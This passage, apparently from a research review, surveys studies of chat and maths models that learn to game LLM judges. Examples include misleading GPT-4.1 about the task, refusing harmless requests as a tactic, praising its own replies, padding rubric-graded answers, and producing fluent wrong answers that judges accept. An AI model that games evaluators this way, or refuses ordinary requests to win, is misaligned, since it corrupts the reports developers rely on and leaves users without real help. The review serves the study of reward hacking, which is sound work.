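The replies from the model trained on comparisons show that it won by misleading the judge, GPT-4.1. Rather than depend on refusals, it led GPT-4.1 to misread the user's request, which made the baseline's reply seem incomplete, and it repeatedly praised its own reply. The 2025 gain from training on Chatbot Arena conversations, by contrast, may have been partly a real improvement.

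On hard prompts, style control cut the second model's odds of beating the baseline from about 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1. But it can't correct for a reply that misleads the judge about the task. The first model's scores rose by four to five points with style control, much as length control had raised the null model's score.

The first model did far worse on hard prompts than on creative writing. This may be because Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts make the judge write its own answer first, which could make an unjustified refusal easier to notice. If this step did help the judge, it did not stop the second model from scoring 86.2 under the same instructions.

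### The remedies that failed

Liu and colleagues tried four remedies. They tested the first three on non-reasoning training judges:

- Larger judges delayed the collapse in reference scores but did not prevent it.
- Rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, did not prevent it either. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when it graded replies. Its agreement with the reference judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, but the chat models still hacked it.
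- A KL penalty failed at all four strengths they tried.

The fourth remedy was to revise the grading instructions to catch the invented-rule replies. The original instructions already told the judge to give very poor marks to any reply crafted to win a high score. The researchers changed the layout and added rules against this specific exploit. GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect the exploit, although OpenAI had trained that model with such manipulation in mind.

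These tests only covered reasoning judges with up to 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might still work. A separate check for refusals of harmless requests would also have caught the first model, though probably not the second.

The main result has two important limits. Only the Llama model did this well on Arena-Hard, and the researchers attribute the two Qwen models' lower scores to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 was also the only benchmark judge, although Arena-Hard supports Gemini 2.5 too. Because GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, they may share weaknesses that another company's judge lacks. The result shows that a weak model can reach the top of Arena-Hard under one of its standard setups, but not how often ordinary training would lead there.

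### Stronger judges with incomplete criteria

Rubrics are now commonly used to train models on open-ended tasks, because separate criteria are easier to check than overall quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training with rubrics has also produced flattery, self-praise and padding.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a stronger judge helps. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B judging which criteria each reply met. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and GPT-4o mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

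Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. This share was much lower with the stronger judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. For example, they gave full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion.

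But a stronger judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them.

The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer replies with more false claims. When the panel rated replies without rubrics on a seven-point scale, scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. No people rated these replies, so the panel's own biases may have contributed to these results.

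Training with a judge can also produce replies that people prefer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blinded test of this. On 50.7% of prompts, most human annotators chose the trained model's reply, and on 8.7% most chose the original model's. Four judge models also favoured the trained model. The annotators weren't experts and might have missed factual errors, but they would have noticed a model that refused to answer.

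### When a script knows the right answer

Most of the evidence so far compares one judge with another, but maths problems allow a firmer test. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026), Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own judgments. The model answered grade-school maths problems, judged whether its answers were correct without seeing the solutions, and was trained to prefer the answers it had judged correct. A script also checked the answers against the true solutions, but training never used the results.

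After two rounds, each with only 128 questions, the judge's pass rate on the test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge was accepting more wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's pass rate did not inflate.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning, to leave it plenty of room for error. A short calculation shows why this matters. If the model's accuracy is a, and the judge accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, then

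pass rate = aT + (1 − a)F.

Since T and F can't exceed 1, the pass rate can exceed the accuracy a by at most 1 − a. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model mostly gets wrong. At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can reach 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.74. When the model could reason on similar problems, its initial accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after training was 0.09.

The convincing errors also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of Zhou's three runs.

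| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges from different companies to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. Training with that panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%, and a judge outside the panel also accepted more of them.

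The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to recalculate the answer and reject it if uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

The method only works if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that reaches its own answer independently of the model's accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. On a programming test, the method helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's programs were wrong.

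It is also less useful for chat, where the judge has nothing exact to match. This probably helps explain why Arena-Hard's similar instruction did not stop the Llama model trained on comparisons.

### Separate judges and larger judges

Zhou's model mostly judged itself. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges that did not change during training. The table gives the results for a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps, on 200 maths problems it had not trained on.

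| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

With the weakest judge, the model ended up getting almost every answer wrong, and the judge accepted all of them. Most of the accepted errors were ordinary, fluent mistakes. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

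Rewarding this small model for correct answers didn't clearly help either, so its lack of real progress doesn't prove that the judges were at fault. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model are better evidence. Its accuracy rose by 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers, but none of the five judges produced an average gain of more than four points at any stage, and three left it much less accurate.

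Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same company, but size was a less reliable guide across companies. Wang measured how much of its initial resistance to wrong answers each judge lost. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first rejected 84% of the small model's wrong answers and later 53%, so it lost 37% of its resistance. The similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B lost 67% and 85%.

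These judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Their results are closest to those of the non-reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues tested, where larger judges also helped but did not solve the problem.

### Predicting the first exploit

A judge may have many flaws, but most do no harm unless the model finds them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that they could predict which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying two rates: how often the model produced a faulty kind of reply before training, and how often the judge accepted it. They called the product exposure.

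Suppose the model writes 256 replies at each training step, and that the judge has three known flaws.

| Faulty pattern | Share of the model's replies | Judge accepts it | Rewarded replies per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 60% | 4.6 |
| B | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |
| C | 4.0% | 10% | 1.0 |

Training can reinforce a pattern only when the model writes it and the judge rewards it, which happens most often with A. Testing the judge alone would suggest that B is the most dangerous flaw, while looking only at the model's habits would suggest C.

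Exposure also gives a rough estimate of when a pattern will take hold. In the main experiments, this happened after 234 to 804 rewarded replies. If the threshold is 400, A would reach it in about 87 steps at its starting rate, and sooner in practice because each reward makes A more common. B would take almost 550 steps at its starting rate.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven judges. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the model's most common faulty pattern in only 2.

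Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect a judge from being exploited. One judge was a version of another that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers, and it graded ordinary answers correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the original. Yet the chat model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on difficult problems, and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted some faulty patterns more readily than the original did.

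Models exploited the judge only on difficult problems. The training method compares each reply with the seven others to the same prompt. A faulty reply gets a boost of about 2.5 units if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted. Genuine solutions are rare on hard problems, so a faulty reply that the judge accepts tends to get a larger boost there. Arena-Hard's prompts are difficult by design, so training on similar prompts with a flawed judge could be risky.

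Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once pattern A fills most of the model's replies, it no longer stands out, and another pattern can replace it if the judge accepts that pattern more often and the model still occasionally produces it. This happened in several runs. Fixing one flaw may also lead the model to exploit another. When the researchers blocked the leading pattern in two runs, a different one took over 10 or 20 steps later.

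The main weakness of the study is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 replies contained any of the 14 patterns studied, and without planting, none took hold within 300 steps. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would include by accident. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns in 3.0% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure still correctly predicted the first exploit every time.

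The judges also had an easier task than Arena-Hard's, because they compared a maths answer with the correct one instead of ranking chat replies. Exposure should matter for chat judges too, because a model can't learn from a reward it never receives. It might explain why only the Llama model, out of the three starting models in the Arena-Hard experiment, reached the top. Llama may have been more inclined to produce the exploit from the start, but nobody has tested this.

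To use exposure as a safety check, a developer must first know which patterns to look for. Lyu and colleagues measured how common the patterns were in 4,000 sample replies from each starting model and problem set. If an exploit appears once in 100,000 replies, a sample of that size would miss it 96% of the time. A training run like the one that produced the invented-rule replies generates more than a million replies, so the same exploit would appear about ten times or more even if training did nothing to encourage it. The judge could reward it each time.
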